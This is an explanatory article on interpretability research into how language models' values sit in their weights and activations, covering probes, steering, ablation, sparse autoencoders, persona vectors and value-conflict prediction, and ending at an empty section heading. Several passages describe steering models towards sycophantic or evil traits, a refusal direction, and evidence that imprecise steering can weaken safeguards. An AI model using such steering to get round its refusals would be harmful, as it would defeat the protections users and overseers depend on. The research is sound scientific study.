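# How learned values are stored in a neural network's weights and shifted by context

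## What does it mean to say that a neural network has values?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. What it computes depends on its weights (also called parameters), a very large set of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every user and question. The values a model shows can still change with the context, which consists of the system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the conversation so far and the current message. For example, a model will usually advise caution if a user asks whether to put all their savings into a single risky share. If the model is first told to speak as a reckless gambler, it may recommend the bet, even though its weights have not changed.

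In research on this subject, a value is roughly a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others across many situations. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a model's values as the latent and stable preference structure that its subjective judgments reflect across contexts. Neither definition specifies what must be true inside the network for such a disposition to exist. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, try to find out. Most of their evidence on values comes from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and published weights, and it may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

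### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the unfinished sentence "She lied to protect her", the last token's vector at first represents little more than the word "her". The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and every token position has one. The numbers in it are activations, which the network computes anew for each input using the same weights.

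Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write a layer's work as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

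Because each block only adds to the vector, the last layer outputs the starting vector plus the contributions of all the blocks. A researcher can therefore ask how much any one block pushed the model towards a particular word.

The attention block moves information between positions, using many heads in parallel. At "her", a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from each token up to and including "her", and turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. It then takes a transformed copy of each token's vector, weights the copies by those proportions and adds the total to the stream at "her". This can add the information that someone lied and that the lie was protective. A system prompt has its effect in the same way. If the developer has written "never excuse dishonesty" at the top, the heads process those words as earlier tokens. The matrices that produce queries,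 keys and copies are weights and do not change, but the proportions depend on the text.

The MLP works on each position separately. It is a collection of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(x \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

Neuron $j$ reads the stream by taking the dot product of $x$ with one weight vector, $k_j$. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into an activation strength. The neuron then multiplies another weight vector, $v_j$, by that strength and writes the product back to the stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues compared the two vectors to an entry in a memory. They conjectured that the key $k_j$ captures a pattern in the text so far and that the "value vector" $v_j$ represents the tokens likely to follow it. ("Value" here is a computing term, unrelated to preferences.) *Are Arithmetic Heuristic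 Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still uses this decomposition to study how models do arithmetic. Many recent models add a second read vector that acts as a gate on each neuron. This makes the activation strength more complicated to compute, but the layer's output is still a weighted sum of the write vectors.

A toy example with two numbers in the stream shows how fixed weights can have an effect in one context but not in another. Suppose someone asks for an insulting poem about a person. Let the first number be the pull towards refusing, and suppose attention has set the second to 1 if the person is real and to −1 if the person is fictional. A neuron reads along $(1,1)$ and writes $(0.5,0)$. Its $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

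For a real person the stream holds $(1,1)$. The dot product is $1+1=2$, so the neuron writes $2 \times (0.5,0) = (1,0)$ and the pull towards refusing doubles from 1 to 2. For a fictional person the stream holds $(1,-1)$, the dot product is $1-1=0$, and the neuron writes nothing. The disposition to protect real people from insult is stored in the weights in both cases, but it has an effect only when the context activates it. In a real model thousands of neurons per layer contribute to the same sum, so a single neuron need not correspond to a single value.

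After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at "her" into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so its earlier words become part of the context for its later ones.

### How training sets the weights

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The developer shows the network an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability of each token given the ones before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document, but it has no fixed habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes an example in which a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and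 Italy.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps training the network to predict tokens, but on examples of good answers to questions and requests. The model learns to reply "Paris" and to match the style of the examples.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, one that a judge chose ($y_c$) and one that the judge rejected ($y_r$). Training lowers the loss

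$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_c - s_r)\big), \qquad s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ measure how far training has raised the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before, $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy, and $\sigma$ here is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Only the gap counts, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often drop, with the rejected one dropping further.

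In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the better ones get higher rewards. In a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. The reward may come from a separate network trained to predict human preferences, or from a check such as whether a sum is right.

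Developers repeat and interleave these stages. Lambert describes some recent recipes in which developers train about ten specialist models and then distil them into one, so a finished model's dispositions rarely trace back to a single dataset.

Researchers who study values usually cannot afford to retrain every weight, and many rely on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trained only an addition to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices:

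$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

The rank of the update is the number of vector pairs that make it up. At rank one, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ a single column $b$, so the update is $(a \cdot x)\,b$. It measures the input along $a$ and scales $b$ by the result, like a neuron without a threshold. Hu and colleagues found that rank one or two could be enough on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, even though the full matrix had rank 12,288. They used tasks such as summarising chats and turning questions into database queries, and did not test how small an update can change a model's values.

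### Behaving, representing and driving

Saying that a model values honesty can mean three things. The behavioural claim is that the model acts as if it held the value, giving answers that favour honesty over convenience across many prompts. The representational claim is that its activations carry the concept of honesty and so differ reliably between honest and dishonest text. The causal claim is that this internal state helps to produce the model's choices, so changing the state would change those choices.

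The claim that a model represents cruelty and the claim that it tends to act cruelly or avoid cruelty need separate evidence. A capable model can explain what makes a scene in a novel cruel, sort cruel remarks from kind ones and write a convincing villain, so some internal state must be tracking cruelty. A model that reliably declines to help a bully also needs the concept, because it has to recognise what it is declining. Finding a "cruelty direction" inside a network therefore doesn't show whether the model tends to act cruelly or avoid cruelty. A model might also avoid cruel sentences without representing cruelty, only because training made certain words improbable, in which case it would miss cruelty in polite language.

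Philosophers disagree about how much of this a value requires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that desiring something means having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Some versions don't require conscious experience, and on those, being disposed to behave in the right ways across a broad enough range of circumstances could be enough to have a value. Representationalists require more internal structure. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow language agents, which are systems built around a language model, to have beliefs and desires.

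*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives a more demanding account, on which not every stable pattern of output is a value. Values may come from outside, as human values do, but they have to become stable constraints on how the agent represents reasons and consequences. Instructions that a new prompt could replace do not qualify, so a model that is courteous only because of its system prompt would not value courtesy. Applied strictly, the standard also counts against any trained disposition that a different prompt can reverse. How many such dispositions exist is an empirical question.

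It is also hard to tell what an internal state represents. An activation that rises on cruel passages might be tracking violent vocabulary rather than cruelty. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes up the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that the cause of a state is not enough to determine what it represents, and adds that this also depends on how later parts of the system use the state. Causal evidence about how a neural network uses an activation therefore helps show what the activation represents. If later layers use it to choose words about blood and hospitals, and it doesn't rise on cruel insults that contain no violent words, then "cruelty" is the wrong label.

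### Tools for looking inside

Most methods for studying values rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes a high-level concept as a direction in activation space, and that the further the residual stream extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The architecture makes this plausible, because neurons read from the stream by dot product and write to it by addition, and both operations work with directions. It remains a hypothesis, and tools that depend on it would miss a concept that the network encodes in a curved or conditional way.

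A single neuron usually does not correspond to a single concept. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016, compared with 0 for an exact right angle, so a great many features can coexist with little interference. Superposition also means that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and that pushing activations along one direction slightly disturbs others.

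A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations, with the network itself frozen, to predict a label such as whether a passage expresses benevolence. A probe that succeeds on fresh examples shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that a probe may even learn the task by itself. Suppose the toy neuron's stream had a third number that records whether the request is in French, and the neuron read it with weight zero. A probe could detect French without error, even though the neuron would behave identically in either language.

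A cheaper way to find a direction is the difference in means. The researcher collects activations from a set $D^+$ of responses that express the value and a set $D^-$ that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} x$$

The direction $v$ also captures any other systematic difference between the two sets. If the benevolent responses are also longer, $v$ will partly represent length.

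Steering tests whether a direction has any effect. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the stream,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

and observes whether the answers change. In the toy case, the difference between the real-person and fictional-person streams is $(1,1)-(1,-1)=(0,2)$. Adding it with $\alpha = 1$ to the fictional case gives $(1,1)$, and the neuron pushes towards refusal although the person is still fictional. Steering has stood in for context. A positive result establishes that the direction can influence behaviour, which is weaker than showing that the model normally relies on it, since a large $\alpha$ can produce activations that no real text would. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that some steering methods improve surface behaviour while doing poorly on robustness, and that imprecise steering may make a model easier to talk out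 of its safeguards.

Ablation works the other way round. The researcher removes something and measures what is lost, either by setting a component to zero or to its average, or by deleting the part of the stream that lies along a direction of unit length $\hat v$:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Deleting the second number in the real-person case leaves $(1,0)$. The neuron then writes $(0.5,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$, so half of its output depended on the person being real. If ablating a supposed value direction doesn't change a model's choices, either the direction was unnecessary for them or another part of the network made up for the loss.

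In one such intervention, described in the survey, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's internal representation of a patient in a medical vignette with one associated with men. The pronouns in the text changed, and the model's answer to whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no. The replacement showed that the model's representation of the patient's sex affected its decision, whereas a probe could have shown only that the model had such a representation.

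All of these methods need a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for candidates without one. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of $a$ at or near zero. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the stream is wide, so that it can separate features in superposition. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, and people or other models name it by looking at the texts that activate it.

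Those names are guesses about candidate parts. Some features never activate, broad features can absorb narrower ones, and the reconstruction always loses something that the original network may have been using. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the case for also looking for interpretable parts in the network's own read and write vectors. Establishing whether a candidate has anything to do with a value still requires steering or ablation.

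### How researchers measure values

The behavioural claim calls for the kind of tests psychologists use, and much of the work borrows from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Basic Human Values* defines a value as a criterion that people use to evaluate actions, people and events. Schwartz's theory names ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for those close to one) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism as near-universal. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) adopts the scheme for models partly because studies in 82 countries support it. Those studies tested people,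 however, and a model's answers need not follow the same circular pattern.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* introduces the four questionnaires Schwartz has developed. Of these, the Portrait Values Questionnaire appears most often in work on language models. Respondents read descriptions of fictional people, each of whom cares about something in particular, and rate how much they resemble each person. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gives models the 40-item version, with answers on a six-point scale.

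A revised version has 57 items, three for each of 19 narrower values. Some respondents rate everything high. *AI and My Values* (2026) explains that the scorer corrects for this by subtracting a respondent's average over all 57 items from their average for each value. Someone who averages 5 on a benevolence value, 3 on a power value and 4.2 overall scores +0.8 on benevolence and −1.2 on power. The correction matters for models that tend to agree with whatever they read. The corrected scores show a respondent's priorities, but not whether they care much about any of the values.

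Questionnaires about fictional strangers differ from the requests models usually handle. Value Portrait, a test by Han and colleagues (2025), tries to be more realistic by using 104 real questions from chat logs, an online forum and an advice column. Each question comes with five possible replies, and the model rates how close each reply is to its own thinking. According to the comparison of tests in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Han and colleagues asked 681 people to rate the replies, then linked a reply to a value only if its ratings correlated with those people's questionnaire scores at 0.3 or more. This bases the test on human data, but a correlation of 0.3 is modest, and a reply that indicates benevolence when a person identifies with it may indicate something else when a model does.

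Zhang and colleagues placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, in a common space with one dimension for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models clustered at the edge of the human range. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their nearest country. About 92 per cent of the squared gap came from a shift in the average answer. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the least varied national group, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that training has crystallised human values into a narrow core. The comparison of averages is sounder than the comparison of spread, which sets one model's repeated answers against the answers of many different people. One person questioned repeatedly would also vary less than a country.

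Dilemmas force a choice between options that serve different values, so a model can't agree with everything. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* uses 366,120 forced choices from eight models. It derives each model's ranking of values from repeated trials, then looks for departures from that ranking under altered conditions. A few studies add tests that are closer to actual behavior. *Teaching Values to Machines* includes a game in which players trade off money for themselves against money for charity. The game is informative about people because they stand to lose something, whereas a model playing it only produces more text.

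Tests of a model's values also supply context that can change its answers. The wording of an item, the order of its options and the instruction to answer with a single number all enter the residual stream along with the question, and any of them can affect the result. Test designers therefore average answers across several versions of each item. Value Portrait, for instance, uses three templates and two orderings. Averaging always produces some set of priorities, but researchers still dispute whether those priorities are stable properties of the model.

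## What do values look like in a model's activations?

To find out what produces a model's answers to questionnaires and dilemmas, researchers look for value directions, which are directions in activation space that separate responses expressing a value from responses that do not. They have found usable directions for dozens of traits and values, mostly in open-weight models of 3 to 35 billion parameters. Interpreting these directions is harder than finding them, because a direction may track a topic, a tone of voice or several values at once.

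### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely used method, which turns a description of a trait in ordinary language into a direction in the model's activations. The paper demonstrated the method on traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (inventing facts).

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute a persona vector for a trait. The researcher writes some instructions that ask for the trait and others that suppress it, and the model answers the same questions under both. One question for "evil" is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an evil answer is to keep the money and return the empty wallet. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and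 for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fall short on either. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the residual stream activations at one layer over the answer's tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the means of these averages for the two sets of answers.

Projecting a new activation onto the vector gives a reading of the trait. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), these readings rose linearly with the level of the trait requested in the system prompt. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) applied the method to altruism, which is closer to a value than hallucination is. They built a vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas and then had the model play economic games. Instructions to be altruistic moved its activations along the vector, but instructions to be selfish left them about where they were with no instruction. Either the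 model already played selfishly by default, or selfishness lies along another direction and the vector measures only altruism.

Steering with the altruism vector changed the model's decisions as well as its words. In the Dictator Game, a player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to someone else. The model gave 15 dollars on average, and 55 after Sun and Zhang added three times the vector to its activations. Its reasons also changed, as it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer when they subtracted that amount and almost never when they added it.

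Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning and to filter out unsafe training data. If training makes a model more sycophantic, its activations should shift along the sycophancy vector. Two things change at once, however, because a fine-tuned model has new weights and also writes different answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates the two effects. Let $h_0(y)$ be the original model's average activation on the text $y$ and $h_1(y)$ the fine-tuned model's, and let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the answers that each of them writes. Then

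$$h_1(y_1) - h_0(y_0) = \big[h_0(y_1) - h_0(y_0)\big] + \big[h_1(y_1) - h_0(y_1)\big]$$

The first bracket measures the change in the text, because it compares both sets of answers under the original weights. The second measures the change in the weights, because it compares the two models on the same answers.

The same work shows that some trait directions are more reliable than others. It scores each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The impoliteness direction separated contemptuous answers from others with an AUROC of 0.98. The sycophancy direction scored only 0.57 at separating answers that centred on disagreement with the user from answers that contained none, so a researcher who relied on it to monitor fine-tuning could miss a large change.

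Most early studies covered a handful of traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and strong steering added no more than 10 points. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and an intractable one started low and stayed there or gave no usable direction. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one intractable one. gpt-oss-20b had 29 natural, 18 steerable and 5 intractable traits. Its counts exclude evil because the model refused to write the examples the method needs.

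The natural traits included all nine that described how a model carries out tasks, such as being ethical, collaborative and goal-oriented. A psychologist who had not seen the results sorted 17 traits of a clinician into desirable and undesirable, and the sorting matched the models' defaults on 16. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults rather than on the defaults themselves. Part of this result follows from their scoring, since a trait that starts at 95 cannot gain more than 5 points. They also steered only towards each trait, so they did not test whether steering away from a default trait would remove it.

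### Recognising a value and acting on it

A persona vector comes from a model told to behave in a certain way. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, started instead from abstract statements about values and tested whether the directions they found also appear when a model reads about concrete events or makes a decision. They studied six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage and patriotism. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. Language models then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. Linear probes trained to predict these scores from each layer's activations did best in the middle layers.

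They then ran the probes on new text. Some of it described events without naming the value, such as, for curiosity, a story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The rest was reasoning about which of two actions to take. In all six models, each value's probe responded more strongly to text involving that value than to text involving the others. The concept of curiosity that a model uses for definitions therefore overlaps with the one it uses for stories and decisions.

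Steering along the probe directions had less consistent effects. Adding the direction for a value made the model more likely to judge a story relevant to that value and to choose the action that served it, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Judgements about abstract statements did not change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract value concepts may act as stable anchors. They also point to a simpler explanation, that the difference may reflect the model's certainty rather than the abstractness of the material. The model was almost certain about most of the abstract statements, and they had removed the stories and dilemmas on which it was almost certain but not the statements. The same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is already close to 1. Adding one to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises 0.99 only to 0.996.

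The probes show that a model represents these ten values, but not which of them it favours. The steering results suggest that these representations affect the model's behaviour, but it is unclear how. The same steering made the model find more equality in stories and choose more equal options, so it may have made the model more likely to detect equality without making it favour equality more. Asking the steered model to pick the option that serves equality least would help to distinguish these two effects.

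There is direct evidence that a network can hold information along a direction without using that direction in its behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two perpendicular directions from the same layer that predicted their targets equally well. Steering along one changed the model's behaviour, but steering along the other, which tracked risk calibration, did not. *GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Shen and colleagues that correlated how strongly a probe detected a value with how the model itself rated actions matching that value. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, and some were negative.

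Directions that change what a model says about itself may also differ from those that change what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the directions that changed self-reported risk-taking were geometrically separate from those that changed risky choices. A direction built from questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on anything other than those answers.

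Sun and Zhang found a similar gap when they steered towards forgiveness. In a trust game with a partner who had already betrayed the model, steering raised the judge's ratings of how forgiving the answers were but made the choices less forgiving. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious sum of about $30. The gap was smaller for altruism. In a game about making amends, strong steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half.

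One defence of the ratings is that they do not depend on a particular judge. In *PERSONA* (2026), language models from three organisations scored the same steered answers, and all three rated each trait steadily higher as the steering grew stronger. This addresses the concern about one judge's bias, but three judges can all mistake forgiving words for forgiving choices. The Dictator Game is better evidence for the causal claim, because steering changed how the model divided the money as well as the language it used.

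### Overlapping values

Even a direction that controls behaviour may control several things at once. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic good separate, as people do. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and gave each sentence four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they kept the grammar correct and added an unrelated object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. People's moral and grammatical ratings of the first set had a correlation of only 0.05.

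The correlation between grammar and morality was 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.39 in Qwen2.5-72B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages. In the closed commercial models that Cho and colleagues tested, grammar ratings were mostly separate from morality, but morality still affected some models' price ratings. In GPT-5.4 nano, moral and price ratings had a correlation of 0.46. The influence ran mainly from morality to the other ratings, since models' moral ratings closely followed human ones and hardly depended on grammar or price.

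The activations showed the same overlap. Cho and colleagues found a direction for each kind of good by difference in means and projected the test sentences onto it. In Qwen2.5-7B, projections onto the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75. Projections onto the moral and economic directions correlated at 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17, so the correlation between two kinds of good can change sign between earlier and later layers, which a comparison at a single layer would miss.

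To test whether the overlap affects the ratings, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they reversed the part of the stream along that direction instead of deleting it:

$$x \leftarrow x - 2\,(x \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Reversing the moral component in the middle layers made the grammar ratings more accurate. It also raised the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Moral information therefore interferes with judgements of grammar and price. But reversal is a stronger intervention than removal, because it makes a cruel act register as a kind one, so it does not measure how much the moral component contributes in normal use.

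Directions for personality traits overlap too. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) extracted directions for the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use most. The cosine was 0.68 between extraversion and openness, and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) describes such directions as only weakly related, with an average cosine of about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. But an average can be near zero even when some pairs are strongly related. The ten cosines in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* average about 0.01 because the positive and negative ones cancel out.

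Removing what a direction shares with other directions can eliminate most of its effect. In the study of risk-taking, a direction built from descriptions of risk attitudes kept only 7 per cent of its effect on self-reports after researchers removed the components it shared with other self-report directions. One built from Big Five profiles kept 33 per cent. The study of a 35-billion-parameter model looked for five separate traits of AI agents and found mainly one axis, which ran from asking the user to acting without asking. All of its measures came from the model's tool use, so the single axis may partly reflect how narrow those measures were.

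Defenders of trait directions can reply that some overlap is correct, because human personality traits are correlated and a model that learned them from human text should reproduce this. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* also reports that forcing the five directions to be at right angles, to remove the overlap, made steering much less effective, apparently because the shared part keeps the activations within their natural range. This defence doesn't cover the overlap between grammar and morality, which people rate independently.

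If directions overlap, the effect of combining traits may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, extracted directions for pairs of personality traits and then tried to rebuild each pair's direction from the directions for its two individual traits. These gave a better approximation than the directions for unrelated traits, but a substantial part remained unexplained. Zeng and colleagues studied behaviour instead, steering Qwen3-8B with each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 general traits. Two steerable traits could weaken each other so that the model showed neither strongly, but this never happened when one of the two was a default trait.

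### Conflicts between values

Values matter most to behaviour when they conflict, and the conflict chatbot users meet most often is between helping and avoiding harm. Refusal is the most visible outcome of this conflict, and work on it helped popularise the search for single directions in activation space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that one such direction mediates refusal in open-weight chat models, so changing a model's activations along it alters whether the model declines a request.

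A direction can have a large effect on refusal without containing everything that makes a model avoid harm. *Persona Non Grata* found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards conscientiousness pushed activations away from refusal, though a conscientious character does not usually care less about harm. Neuroticism was the only Big Five trait aligned with refusal. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the first stage of post-training made it harder to steer OLMo-3-7B into rude answers but did not suppress evil ones, which dropped only once preference optimisation began. They read this as consistent with separate axes for refusal and harm. In gpt-oss-20b, Zeng and colleagues could bring out the evil trait with a vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model, and the refusals that remained appeared in its written reasoning.

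Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked directly for the priority between two values. They wrote 379 requests that each set two of ten values against each other. In one, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest that night without professional help, which pits helpfulness against harmlessness. In some conditions, they specified in the system prompt which value should come first. A judge model scored how far each answer preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two scores was the outcome to predict.

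Their method gives each value a number, called a loading, on an axis that all the values share. In its simplest form, the predicted margin between values $i$ and $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,(a \cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector after some standardisation, $a$ is the shared axis and $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the loadings. Suppose honesty has a loading of 0.5, privacy 0.1 and helpfulness −0.4. The margin between honesty and helpfulness is then 0.9 times the position on the axis, and the margin between privacy and helpfulness is 0.5 times it. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.4 for honesty against privacy, so a researcher can predict that conflict without any examples of it.

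Che and Wu tested this by withholding one pair of values at a time. Average AUROC for the withheld pair ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When they included some examples of the pair, they could predict the outcome from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88. A classifier that used only the words of the request and the instruction reached 0.68 to 0.70, but it ignored word order, so a stronger text classifier might close some of the gap. Removing a refusal direction left most of the predictive signal in place, which suggests that the axis reflects more than whether the model is about to refuse.

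Steering Qwen2.5-7B with directions composed from the other pairs also moved the priority the intended way in all eight pairs tested. The margin changed by 42.8 points on average between negative and positive steering, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions.

But these directions were not very specific. When Che and Wu used the direction for one conflict to steer another, the margin moved more than 10 points the intended way in 86 per cent of 90 comparisons. The axis they share seems mostly to contrast helpfulness and user autonomy with the protective values, such as privacy and fairness. Conflicts among the protective values were harder to predict. With only ten pairs to learn from, and a single pair connecting privacy to the other values, the method put honesty and fairness in the wrong order relative to privacy.

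In this formula, every margin is a multiple of the same number, $a \cdot h$, so a context that raises this number strengthens the value with the higher loading in every conflict. Describing a prompt that made a model favour honesty more over privacy, but no more over helpfulness, would require a second axis. Che and Wu found that a second axis improved predictions only slightly, but they tested this on only five pairs. They present the result as predictive structure and do not claim to have identified how the model normally settles a conflict.

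### Do different models share value directions?

If value directions reflected something general about how networks learn values, we might expect separately trained models to have similar ones. *GYROval* tests this with scenarios that each offer two legitimate actions at opposite ends of a cultural axis, either from obedient to emancipative values or from sacred to secular values. The researchers trained probes on the activations of four open-weight models to predict which end the model would choose. In all eight combinations of model and axis, the probes beat always guessing the more common choice, by 7 to 40 percentage points.

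The models' directions rarely matched. Three of the models have a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the researchers could compare their directions without conversion. Five of the six cosine similarities were within two standard deviations of the value expected from random vectors. The sixth was 0.30, between two models that Russian companies had fine-tuned, and that similarity may come from a common base model.

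A low cosine between directions in two networks is weak evidence that they represent a concept differently. Training doesn't force networks to use the same coordinates, so the same concept could lie along unrelated directions in each. A fairer comparison is whether scenarios with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, which does not depend on the coordinates. By that measure, three of the four models resembled one another, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.69. The fourth, a-vibe, resembled none of them, perhaps because its developers had replaced its tokenizer. However, the resemblance among the three could come from topics and wording that the scenarios share rather than from values.

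The researchers also wrote each model's direction into its activations, which reversed between 50 and 100 per cent of its choices, depending on the model and the axis. In three of the four models, the intervention worked best at or near the first layer, before the network had processed much of the scenario. The test's layout may explain this. The order of the options was fixed, and the emancipative or secular action came second in 91.5 per cent of the items whose layout the researchers could classify. A direction that separates the two choices may therefore partly represent answering with the second option. This would also help explain why, on the sacred–secular axis, a direction from the T-lite model reversed nine of nine choices in Qwen3-8B although the two models' own directions were almost at right angles. *GYROval* warns that a signal that can change choices under intervention does not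 necessarily govern them otherwise.

The direction found for a trait can also vary within a single model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at many points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they still steered the finished assistant. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a steering vector. They produced distinct directions for the same behaviour, all about equally effective. A model may therefore have a range of directions that influence honest behaviour rather than a single honesty direction.

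### When steering fails or backfires

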